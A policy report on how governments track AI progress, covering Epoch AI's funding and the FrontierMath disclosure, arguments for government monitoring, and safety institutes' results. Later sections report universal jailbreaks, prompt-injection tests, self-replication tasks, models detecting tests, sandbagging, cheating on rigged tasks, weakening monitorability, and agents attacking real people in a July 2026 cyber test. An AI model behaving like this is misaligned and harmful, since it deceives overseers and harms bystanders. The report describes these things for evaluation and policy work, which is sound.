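| Date | Coefficient Giving's grant | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
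| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data centre tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

These grants total $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. The total is more than four times what Epoch AI spent in 2025, even though its spending rose by 70% that year. Epoch AI doesn't say how many years the October 2026 grant is meant to cover.

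Many of the series that governments quote rely on one donor, Coefficient Giving, and could shrink or stop if its priorities changed. The donor also has a professional interest in the subject. Its managing director for AI governance told Epoch AI that Epoch's reports often supplied estimates for Coefficient Giving's own analysis of when advanced AI will arrive. Using the estimates gives the donor a reason to want accurate data, and there is no sign that it has influenced a figure.

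Epoch AI also does paid work, and it discloses the dates and topics but not the amounts. Its clients since 2024 include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. It has also advised the UK's DSIT and, in 2026, the EU AI Office, which supervises some of Epoch's other clients.

Google DeepMind commissioned a project on combining scores from different benchmarks, and the method helped Epoch AI launch its Capabilities Index, which ranks Google's models against its competitors'. Epoch AI also publishes estimates of chip sales and invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. It discloses all of this and says that, when choosing partners, it looks for full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

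METR relies on donations. It has said in its evaluation reports that AI companies do not pay it for the evaluations, though they provide free access to models and credits for running them. This avoids a direct financial conflict, but METR still needs the companies' cooperation, as Anthropic's redactions to its October 2026 assessment showed.

The outside groups also have ties to one another. METR paid Epoch AI to develop a software engineering benchmark. METR's Ajeya Cotra was on Epoch AI's board in January 2026. The AI Futures Project used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to set the rate of software progress in its forecasting model. If a forecast from the AI Futures Project agrees with Epoch AI's trends, that may be partly because the model uses Epoch AI's index.

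### The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was funding them. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, so it could in principle have trained its model on them.

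Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied on the LessWrong forum in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. He said the group had made a mistake by not being more transparent. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that Epoch AI was withholding some problems that OpenAI had not seen.

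Those unseen problems offer a partial check, because a model that had trained on the others should do noticeably worse on them. For a harder set that OpenAI commissioned later, Epoch AI kept back 20 of the 48 private problems. With numbers this small, the check would catch only a large effect. If a model's true success rate were 40% on both groups, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 14 percentage points.

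Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 itself in April 2025 and published a score of about 10%, which shows that it was willing to publish a result awkward for OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. The score was lower than the one reported in December, but the model and test conditions were also different, so the drop is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

Epoch AI now publishes its funders and clients, and it has committed to disclosing sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. OpenAI remains a client, and in 2026 it paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data. For governments, the main concern is when such ties are disclosed. During FrontierMath's first six weeks, an official who cited it as an independent test could not have known that it was funded by a company whose models it was meant to measure.

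### The case for relying on outside data

Many of the problems above are visible because Epoch AI publishes its data and methods. Anyone who reads the chart notes can see that the 74% figure comes from a small sample. South Korea's science ministry could check the list of the country's models and notice that three were missing. Stanford HAI says it copied the database on 12 February 2026 and warns that earlier counts may not match. In these cases, the officials who dropped a caveat or didn't check a list bear much of the responsibility.

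Open data lets others check a calculation, but it can't supply facts that developers keep secret, and commercial sources such as Quid aren't open.

A more basic defence of using private data is that governments often have no alternative. No statistical agency publishes a series on the training compute of individual models, the world's stock of AI chips or the length of tasks that AI can complete. Without data from Epoch AI and METR, the Council of Economic Advisers would have had to leave out nine of its 14 charts or commission the work itself.

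Business use of AI is an exception because official surveys cover it. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that 78% of organisations used AI in 2024, a figure from the AI Index. It also cites the Census Bureau's estimate that about 10% of firms were using AI to produce goods and services in September 2025. The questions differ, and Haag explains that private surveys tend to include too many large firms, which are more likely to use AI. With two sources, readers can see that the answer depends heavily on who is asked and how. The council had only one source for most of the other quantities in its report.

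## Why might a government want its own figures, and why might it not?

A government that collected its own data would have a second source for many of these quantities. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) set out an early and detailed plan for doing so. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at Anthropic. They argued that officials learned about AI mainly by convening experts, which was too slow and irregular for a technology that kept surprising them.

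Under their plan, governments would measure the reliability of AI systems already in use, whether they work equally well for different groups of people, and what harm they cause. Governments would also follow new capabilities by tracking benchmark scores, the number of research papers, and the data, compute and money that go into AI. For example, officials could estimate training compute from research papers, then check whether public grants still paid for experiments on the scale that companies were running.

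Whittlestone and Clark expected in-house work to serve policy better, because the government would choose what to measure and those doing the measuring would work closely with policymakers. The work would also teach public servants enough about AI to advise other departments. A government that owned its datasets and tools could reuse them when its questions changed, and would depend less on what outside groups chose to cover.

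Whittlestone and Clark suggested that outside researchers could take on work that needs deep technical expertise, such as reading new papers to judge how far image generators have advanced. The government would set the objectives and keep the combined datasets, search tools and indexes. They also suggested starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a known policy need, because they feared that a government might set up a measurement body whose results no decision-maker used.

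They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would pay for measurement schemes that served their commercial interests. This has only partly happened. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but most of Epoch AI's money comes from a philanthropic donor.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to analyse only what an ordinary customer could get, without privileged access to companies' internal information. That was workable while developers still described their models in detail, but the limit matters more now than it did in 2021.

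### From public sources to company records

In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, hardware or training compute. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of how the British government could monitor the technology, gives this as an example of the risk of relying on outside providers. The institute, a British research body, valued Epoch AI's database for its consistent comparisons across hundreds of models, but pointed out that the database would miss unreleased models and cover only past developments.

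The institute thought government was well placed to fill such gaps. It could require developers to report compute and training data in a standard format, and require cloud companies to ask for the same documents from customers who rent chips for training. Companies might also trust a government with commercially sensitive information they would not publish. Regulators would do part of the work in the fields they know. The medicines regulator, for instance, already deals with the makers of diagnostic devices. The institute suggested several pilots, including regular statistics on compute use and a request that developers tell the government before starting large training runs.

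In *Advanced AI*, a 2024 briefing for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, Juijn proposed a foresight unit in the EU AI Office. Juijn blamed a lack of foresight for the large changes the EU had to make to its AI Act after general-purpose models took off. The unit would draw up several scenarios for future compute, then work with academics and civil society to identify the capabilities and risks that each might bring. Juijn thought the office suited the job because its staff would already be evaluating models and dealing with the large developers.

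Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided that they had to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. A government can't enforce a limit on training compute if it doesn't know where the chips are, and the right limit changes as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. For a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today, the requirement after two years would be

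10^25 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP at the slow rate

10^25 / 60^2 ≈ 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP at the fast rate

At 35% utilisation, reaching the first figure would take 400 H100s about three months, while a single H100 could reach the second in about the same time. A regulator would need to know which figure was closer to the truth before deciding whom to watch, and developers have the best evidence.

Barnett wants governments to require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. Governments could also use outside audits and resident inspectors like those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Much of the case for these measures depends on a government wanting the option to restrain AI development. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training runs may be less useful to a government that relies mainly on legal liability or on companies' own safety reports.

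In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, looked at what the US government should do as AI companies automate their own research. It found conflicting evidence on whether progress was speeding up. Anthropic's benchmarking put its recent Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration. IFP wants Congress to give the US safety institute at least $84 million a year. It also wants the safety institute to place staff inside AI companies, where they would see major research projects and models used internally.

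However, IFP opposes a legal duty to disclose most of the data, and would keep such duties for matters like risk management and incidents. It lists figures that companies should publish voluntarily, such as how they divide compute between training, experiments and customers, and how often people review work done by AI. It generally prefers publication to confidential reporting, since outside experts could then model the trends. But under a voluntary system, companies can publish only the numbers that suit them and stop when those numbers become unflattering.

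### What a government can do that outsiders can't

The clearest advantage of government tracking is legal power. The EU can fine a developer that refuses to disclose its training compute, while Epoch AI can only ask for the figure. But such powers often stop at the border. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that companies develop many frontier capabilities outside the UK, beyond the reach of British regulators. A large market like the EU can make disclosure a condition of doing business there, but a small country has less leverage. A government can also use its legal power to collect the figures and then pay an outside group to analyse them, so it needs to build little else.

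Access to secret information could help governments resolve disagreements like the one between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's trends. Officials could examine Anthropic's internal tests to see whether the tasks, the models or the scoring explained the difference. Companies sometimes give outsiders access, as Anthropic did with METR, but on their own terms. Intelligence agencies can also gather information on foreign developers that would never cooperate, and IFP wants US agencies to do more of this in China. But nobody outside government can check a conclusion that rests on secret evidence.

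Continuity is a weaker argument for government tracking than it looks, because both outside projects and government bodies can falter. Whittlestone and Clark mention a yearly Amazon contest for robots that pick items from shelves, which produced information about progress in robotics until Amazon ended it after 2017. The US safety institute has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Epoch AI, an outside group, is still adding to its databases. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the institute in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. A law would make the institute harder to abolish but would not ensure that it kept publishing.

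Supporters of in-house capacity also appeal to public accountability. IFP argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate a shift of resources across companies and agencies. The Ada Lovelace Institute makes a similar point about deciding which information is too dangerous to release. Both arguments are about who should make decisions, and a minister can still answer for a decision based on outside data such as Epoch AI's. Making a minister responsible for a figure doesn't make it more accurate, but it does give legislators someone to question about a mistake, if the agency publishes enough for them to notice it.

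### Why a government might leave the work to others

Hiring is difficult for governments because AI companies pay so well. In 2024, Juijn estimated that these companies paid technical staff more than $400,000 a year, compared with €50,000 to €60,000 for similar jobs at the EU AI Office. The office was aiming for about 100 employees by the end of 2025. Juijn assumed that 20 would be technology specialists and that half of those would work on enforcement and evaluation. On those assumptions, ten people might have to oversee more than 100 models above the EU's compute threshold in 2026, although Juijn warned that the number of models could be much smaller.

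Tracking trends takes fewer people than enforcing a law. Epoch AI tracks them with 21 full-time staff, and an official doesn't need an AI engineer's skills to read company accounts or building permits. But testing models requires scarce engineers, and Juijn suggests working with universities and civil society to make up for the shortage.

Governments are also slow to start. In March 2023 the British government proposed a central team for horizon scanning, an organised search for early signs of developments that may need a policy response. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the first version was not due for more than a year. On METR's original trend, time horizons more than triple in a year. METR, by contrast, took two days to analyse OpenAI's loss data. But once a reporting duty is in place, a government can be faster than any outside group, because a developer could notify officials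 before training begins, while Epoch AI usually has to wait until the model is released.

Political pressure is harder to deal with. Whittlestone and Clark want governments to compare their own AI industries with those of other countries, and every government would like to come out well. A government that restricts chip exports also has a reason to prefer figures that show the restrictions working. Being close to decision-makers, which supporters cite as a main benefit of in-house work, increases the danger. IFP recommended giving the US safety institute a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. Three months later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported concerns about the institute's independence after its staff were asked to report informally to a White House office.

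Outside forecasting groups depend on donors and companies, so they face different pressures than officials do. An outside series and a government series can therefore serve as checks on each other.

That check fails if both use the same data. Even the arguments for government monitoring rely on Epoch AI. Juijn names its work as one of two particularly valuable sources and thanks its director for feedback, and Barnett cites its data to show that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. A government unit that began with Epoch AI's database would repeat its errors at public expense. Whittlestone and Clark recommend that officials look for existing measures before creating new ones. A second estimate is worth paying for when it uses evidence the first lacked, such as developers' own records.

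### What the existing bodies cost

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the budget figures for the US safety institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The table lists them alongside the budgets of the US Energy Information Administration, Epoch AI and the institute's British counterpart.

| Organisation | Amount | What the amount covers |
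|---|---|---|
| US safety institute | $11 million | Annual budget before a requested rise to $28 million for fiscal 2027 |
| UK safety institute | £100 million | Initial funding that the government announced in 2023 for the taskforce that became the institute |
| US Energy Information Administration | $135 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2024 |
| Epoch AI | Under $12 million | Spending in 2025 |

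The safety institutes test models, the energy agency surveys a whole industry, and Epoch AI mostly works from public evidence. Epoch AI's October 2026 grant is about twice the US institute's annual budget, but it may have to last several years. The US institute's next budget is uncertain. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels for science agencies as unsettled, with the current stopgap expiring on 11 December.

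Still, Epoch AI spends less than a tenth of what the energy agency does, and a rich country could easily afford a tracking unit of Epoch AI's size. IFP proposes $84 million for the US safety institute, three times the administration's request, to fund much broader work, including testing models and advising the rest of the government.

### Arrangements in between

A government can pay for outside work, borrow people or have its own staff check outside estimates. The Ada Lovelace Institute's study is an example of paid work. Britain's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport helped pay for it through UK Research and Innovation, a public research funder, which provided initial hypotheses and requested particular outputs. The study warned the government against relying solely on outsiders. The institute states that the findings follow academic standards of independence and do not represent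 the department's views. A commissioned study can answer a specific question, but it goes out of date unless somebody pays for an update.

Grants suit work that has to continue for years, such as maintaining a database. They usually give the government less control than commissions do over what the recipient covers. Whittlestone and Clark's condition that core datasets stay within government would protect the data if the recipient closed or changed its priorities.

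Secondments, in which an employer lends staff to another organisation, could ease the pay problem if that employer kept paying the salary. But they also create conflicts of interest. An engineer on loan from a frontier developer might have to assess that developer shortly before returning to it. IFP's plan to place officials inside AI companies has a related risk, since officials who depend on their hosts for information may become reluctant to criticise them.

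The closest precedent for government staff following up outside work comes from facial analysis. In 2018 Gender Shades, a project by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial systems from companies including IBM and Microsoft performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The next year, NIST evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and also found significant differences between demographic groups. Gender Shades had tested software that classifies people by gender, while NIST tested software that recognises faces, so the NIST study was not a strict replication. But it covered far more systems and added some 1,200 pages of technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark note that Gender Shades had itself built on an earlier NIST dataset and method.

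Officials could check compute estimates in a similar way. The EU AI Office could compare the figures that developers report with Epoch AI's estimates for the same models, allow for differences in definitions, and publish only the typical error. Users of Epoch AI's database would then know better how far to trust its speculative entries, and no developer's figure would become public.

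## What have government AI safety institutes measured so far?

Most of the in-house capacity governments have built is for testing models. Britain's AI Security Institute has published the broadest set of results. The US centre released detailed evaluations until 2026, then stopped. The EU AI Office gained its main powers only in August 2026.

The three bodies have different jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within DSIT, the science ministry. The US centre is the government's main point of contact for companies that want their systems tested, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The EU AI Office enforces a law and can use testing to check whether developers comply.

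Their budgets also differ widely. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts the US centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for the latter. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an additional £120 million for the British institute but doesn't specify how many years this covers.

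| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Research on the risks of advanced AI | Testing with industry, guidance and voluntary standards | Enforcing the rules for general-purpose models |
| Staff | Largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, by the UK government's account in 2025 | Small, with no permanent director in November 2026 | Aimed for about 100 by the end of 2025 |
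| Budget | About $80 million a year, plus the new money | $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers, sometimes before release | By voluntary agreement | Can require it by law |
| Main publications | Test results, research papers and software | Guidance, and test reports until 2026 | Guidelines for developers |

The US centre's duties include making voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows innovation policy. British access also depends on cooperation. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The EU AI Office doesn't need a developer's consent, but it needs people who can run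 the tests, and Juijn assumed it would have only about ten.

### Britain's Frontier AI Trends Report

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models since November 2023. For two years it shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The report draws on tests of more than 30 models and concentrates on those released between 2022 and October 2025. It covers cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the ability to work without supervision, safeguards against misuse, and effects on society.

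For most tests, the institute ran each model ten times on each task, calculated the share of successes for each task and averaged the results. It estimated the uncertainty from how much the tasks differed:

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the success rates and n is the number of tasks. In an illustrative test with 50 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points, so a 5-point gap between two models could easily be due to chance.

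The table gives some of the main results and whether an outside group could have produced them.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Possible for an outside group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 | Yes, after release |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 | Yes, after release |
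| Score on open-ended biology questions, relative to experts with PhDs | 40% lower, 2022 | 60% higher, 2025 | Mostly, though public versions may refuse some questions |
| Success on simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 | Yes, after release |
| Expert time needed to get round a model's biological safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later | Yes, but safest with the developer's permission |

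The cyber result is a useful check on METR's findings. The institute applied METR's time-horizon method to its own tasks and found that the length of task AI could complete doubled about every eight months, or possibly faster, which is close to METR's original seven. Agreement between separate sets of tests is better evidence than a second analysis of METR's data would be, though the institute used experts' estimates of how long its tasks take people instead of timing anyone. The institute's figure of just over an hour is now far out of date, since METR's warning about horizons above 16 hours came only five months after the figure was published.

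The institute may also have underestimated the pace of progress. For some models released before 2025, it tested a later, updated version but plotted the result at the original release date. This makes the early models look better than they were at release, which flattens the trend.

Some of the biology results are less dramatic than they sound. Experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%. In another study, people without a scientific background tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those using AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable set compared with those using only the internet, but the success rate rose by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have, which is still a large effect for a dangerous skill. The institute's confidence interval of 2.8 to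 7.9 for the odds ratio would put that figure between 41% and 66%.

The safeguards result compares only two models, too few to show a trend. The institute found that protection depended mostly on the developer's effort and hardly at all on the model's capability. It found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, meaning a method that gets around the safeguards for many kinds of malicious request.

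Scores also depend on the tester's effort. The institute's engineers spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave one model, which raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A poorly staffed institute could therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is.

The AI Security Institute needed outside data for some findings. To study whether larger models are more persuasive, it used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models whose developers don't disclose it. It also estimated that open models, which anyone can download and modify, were four to eight months behind closed ones, with the lower figure based on Artificial Analysis data and the higher one on METR's. The institute has since measured the gap itself for cyber capabilities. It found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well as closed models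 released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as a way to cut through hype and misinformation, which it can do only if it is current. The AI Security Institute planned regular editions, but in early December 2026 its website was still promoting the first. New results have come out in separate studies instead. The institute also publishes software that others can use for testing, and in June 2026 it released more of the code behind its own evaluations.

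### What early access adds

Measuring most of the trends in the table did not require access to the models before release. An outside group with enough money and expertise could have tested the same models a little later and found nearly the same trends. The main benefit of early access is that developers can fix what testers find before release. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says that the institute already helps companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used.

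The institute sometimes also gets versions of models whose safeguards differ from those in the public release. This matters for dangerous subjects, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. But the institute often can't fine-tune the models it tests, so it can't fully explore what a determined attacker might get from a model after stealing its weights.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), published on 2 December, relied on the institute's pre-release tests to track whether people or software could catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. Often a second model reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. In May the institute had predicted that such oversight would become harder. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties it depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute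 had expected. An outside group could study released models in a similar way, but companies often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning.

Even tests just before release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before the public gets it. Those risks also depend heavily on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo is trying to become such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the argument applies equally to government testers.

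Testing powerful models also creates risks. In July 2026, during one of the British institute's cyber tests, AI agents with internet access took action against real people who had nothing to do with the task. The institute reported this in August and paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had resumed most testing by 1 October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reviewing how it designs its tests.

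The agents had internet access because real attackers have it. If future tests allow less access, the institute may find it harder to compare new cyber results with old ones, because a lower score could come from either a weaker model or a more restrictive test.

### When a model suspects a test

A test is meant to reveal how a model would behave in real use, which is difficult if the model can tell when it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the British institute reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

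Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate x when it suspects a test and at rate y when it doesn't. The evaluator will observe

observed rate = 0.96x + 0.04y

If the model never misbehaves when suspicious but does so 10% of the time otherwise, the observed rate will be 0.4%, which is 25 times too low. The evaluator would see about four cases in 1,000 runs. But this is the worst case. A model can consider that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. Its rate of misbehavior is then the same whether or not it is suspicious, and the test is accurate.

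The evidence on how much suspicion changes behaviour is thin. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reported a small experiment on the public version of the same underlying model. The task was a trap that offered an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and chose the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments. On a different task, with less obvious flaws in the scoring, Fable 5.2 did cheat.

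Anthropic has looked inside its models, as well as at what they write, for signs that they suspect a test. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, reviewers found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed. Readers therefore can't tell whether to adjust the audit's other results up or down, or by how much.

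Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the July incident for the British institute by recreating it in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). In the original test, Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people by tampering with software they used. In the simulations, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

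Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported that newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated scenario but also said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer, or they may just be better at recognising tests.

Knowing that it is being tested affects a model's results less on tests of what it can do than on tests of how it chooses to behave. A model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, whether or not it thought it was being tested. Capability tests can still mislead if a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately does worse than it could. For its Trends Report, the British institute searched more than 2,700 test transcripts and found no model reasoning openly about underperforming. In a few cases, models did notice that they were being tested and acted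 differently. The search covered models from 2025 and earlier and could have missed sandbagging that left no trace in the written reasoning.

One way to avoid this problem is to observe models in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and internal use, alongside conventional tests. Developers hold the monitoring records, so an institute would need more access to use them than it gets by testing a model through an ordinary software connection.

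### The US centre: evaluations, then silence

The US centre has had three names in about three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, when leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, on the orders of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". The official description of its main role is almost the same as the one NIST gave in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

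The best-known publication from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a September 2025 evaluation that compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI tested them on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it had built with universities and government agencies.

In software engineering and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. GPT-5-mini performed about as well as DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less to use, on average. The security differences were much larger. When the centre hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents were working with, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents based on American models. When the testers used a common jailbreak,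 that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many of the Chinese government's misleading narratives as the American models did.

These results are more useful to a buyer than the British trends because the centre named the models. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so outside groups could repeat the tests that used public benchmarks. But some of the security gap may come from how the companies release their models rather than where they are based. The British institute has found that downloadable models are especially hard to protect, since users can remove their safeguards. Lutnick used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but his department publishes them and has an interest in how American companies compare.

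In 2026 the centre stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems were performing. ABC News reports that in August Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had called on policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The centre still publishes guidance on how evaluators should test models. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft advice for measuring "uplift", the extent to which AI improves what people can do.

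The centre also lost two directors in 2026. One was hired in April and fired within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. A White House office asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to two anonymous former government officials.

Critics fear that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions and change or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the small, neglected centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but even a better-funded centre would help only the officials who see its results if it published nothing.

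The dates suggest that the new reporting arrangement did not stop the reports, since Congress was already asking about their absence in August and the request to staff was still recent in November. Ending the arrangement might therefore not bring them back. If they do return, a finding that embarrasses an American company would be the best evidence of independence.

Britain's experience suggests that an institute can be close to political leaders and still publish. On 29 November 2026, the institute wrote to Burnham about the growing risks from AI, and he had it publish the letter the next day. The institute said current safety methods had "significant limitations" and found no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). But the letter supported Burnham's call for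 international action, so publishing it was easy. The institute's account of its own July incident is stronger evidence of openness, because it was embarrassing.

### What the institutes don't track

None of the three bodies publishes a regular series on training compute, the cost of training or the world's stock of AI chips. The US centre compared the cost of using GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek, but only at a single point in time. The British institute has surveyed some kinds of AI use. In one survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. Britain is also setting aside £10 million a year for separate work on how AI will change jobs and industry, according to HM Treasury. That is more than the US centre's entire annual allocation.

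Governments created the British and American institutes to study what models can do. The institutes would have to ask developers for figures on compute or cost, and developers could refuse. The EU AI Office can demand such information, but its job is to supervise individual companies, not to produce statistics.

The gap still makes the test results less useful for setting compute thresholds. The British institute's Trends Report doesn't name the models or developers, so outsiders can't match its scores with Epoch AI's compute estimates. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to cooperate. If developers supplied the figures, the institute could keep the models and developers anonymous and still publish the range of compute used by the models that reached each capability level.

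Evidence on how far AI is speeding up AI research has a similar weakness. In its letter to Burnham, the institute refers to "evidence that this is accelerating development" and calls the eventual extent "highly uncertain", in a passage he read to members of Parliament (transcribed in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute can test whether a model can do simplified research tasks, but it can't measure how much faster a company works as a result.

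The Trends Report also warns that it is not a forecast. The eight-month doubling time describes models up to 2025, so a minister who wants to know what models will be able to do in two years needs a separate forecast.

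## Can governments forecast AI progress themselves?

Several governments have teams that look years ahead, but most of these teams write scenarios or scan for new risks. They rarely predict what AI will be able to do by a given date. Governments have published little about how accurate officials' numerical forecasts have been.

### The units that look ahead

Britain divides the work among several bodies. The Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, produces long-range studies and helps other departments do their own. The Joint Intelligence Organisation writes assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council. Its subjects include emerging technology. Unlike outside groups, it can combine secret intelligence with open sources.

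The team closest to frontier AI is in the AI Security Institute. The institute's 2026 advertisement for a Head of AISI Insights describes a team that writes for officials and ministers. Its staff report quickly on new developments, assess information from all sources and maintain a matrix of AI risks for the whole of government. With the institute's researchers, they also maintain its "institutional view on AI trajectories". The head starts on £71,525 a year and must already hold the clearance that Britain requires for regular access to top-secret material, which suits intelligence analysts better than AI engineers.

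The European Commission's Joint Research Centre monitored AI through a project called AI Watch. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Watch found that private benchmarks and competitions drove much of the recent progress in AI, but that policymakers could not tell from scores alone what AI could do now or later. So even with a correct forecast of a benchmark score, officials would still have to work out its consequences.

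Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, in the Prime Minister's Office, writes national scenarios and trains civil servants in foresight. In 2024, Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight organisation, ranked 35 possible disruptions by likelihood, impact and how soon they might happen. AI running wild was among them. A ranking like this helps officials choose what to study, but it doesn't predict when a model will acquire a particular dangerous ability.

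### Scenarios, indicators and probabilities

A scenario describes one way the future could go, likely or not, so that officials can test their plans against it. An early-warning indicator is a measurable sign, chosen in advance, that a scenario is getting closer. A probability forecast gives the chance that a defined event will happen by a certain date, so people can score it afterwards.

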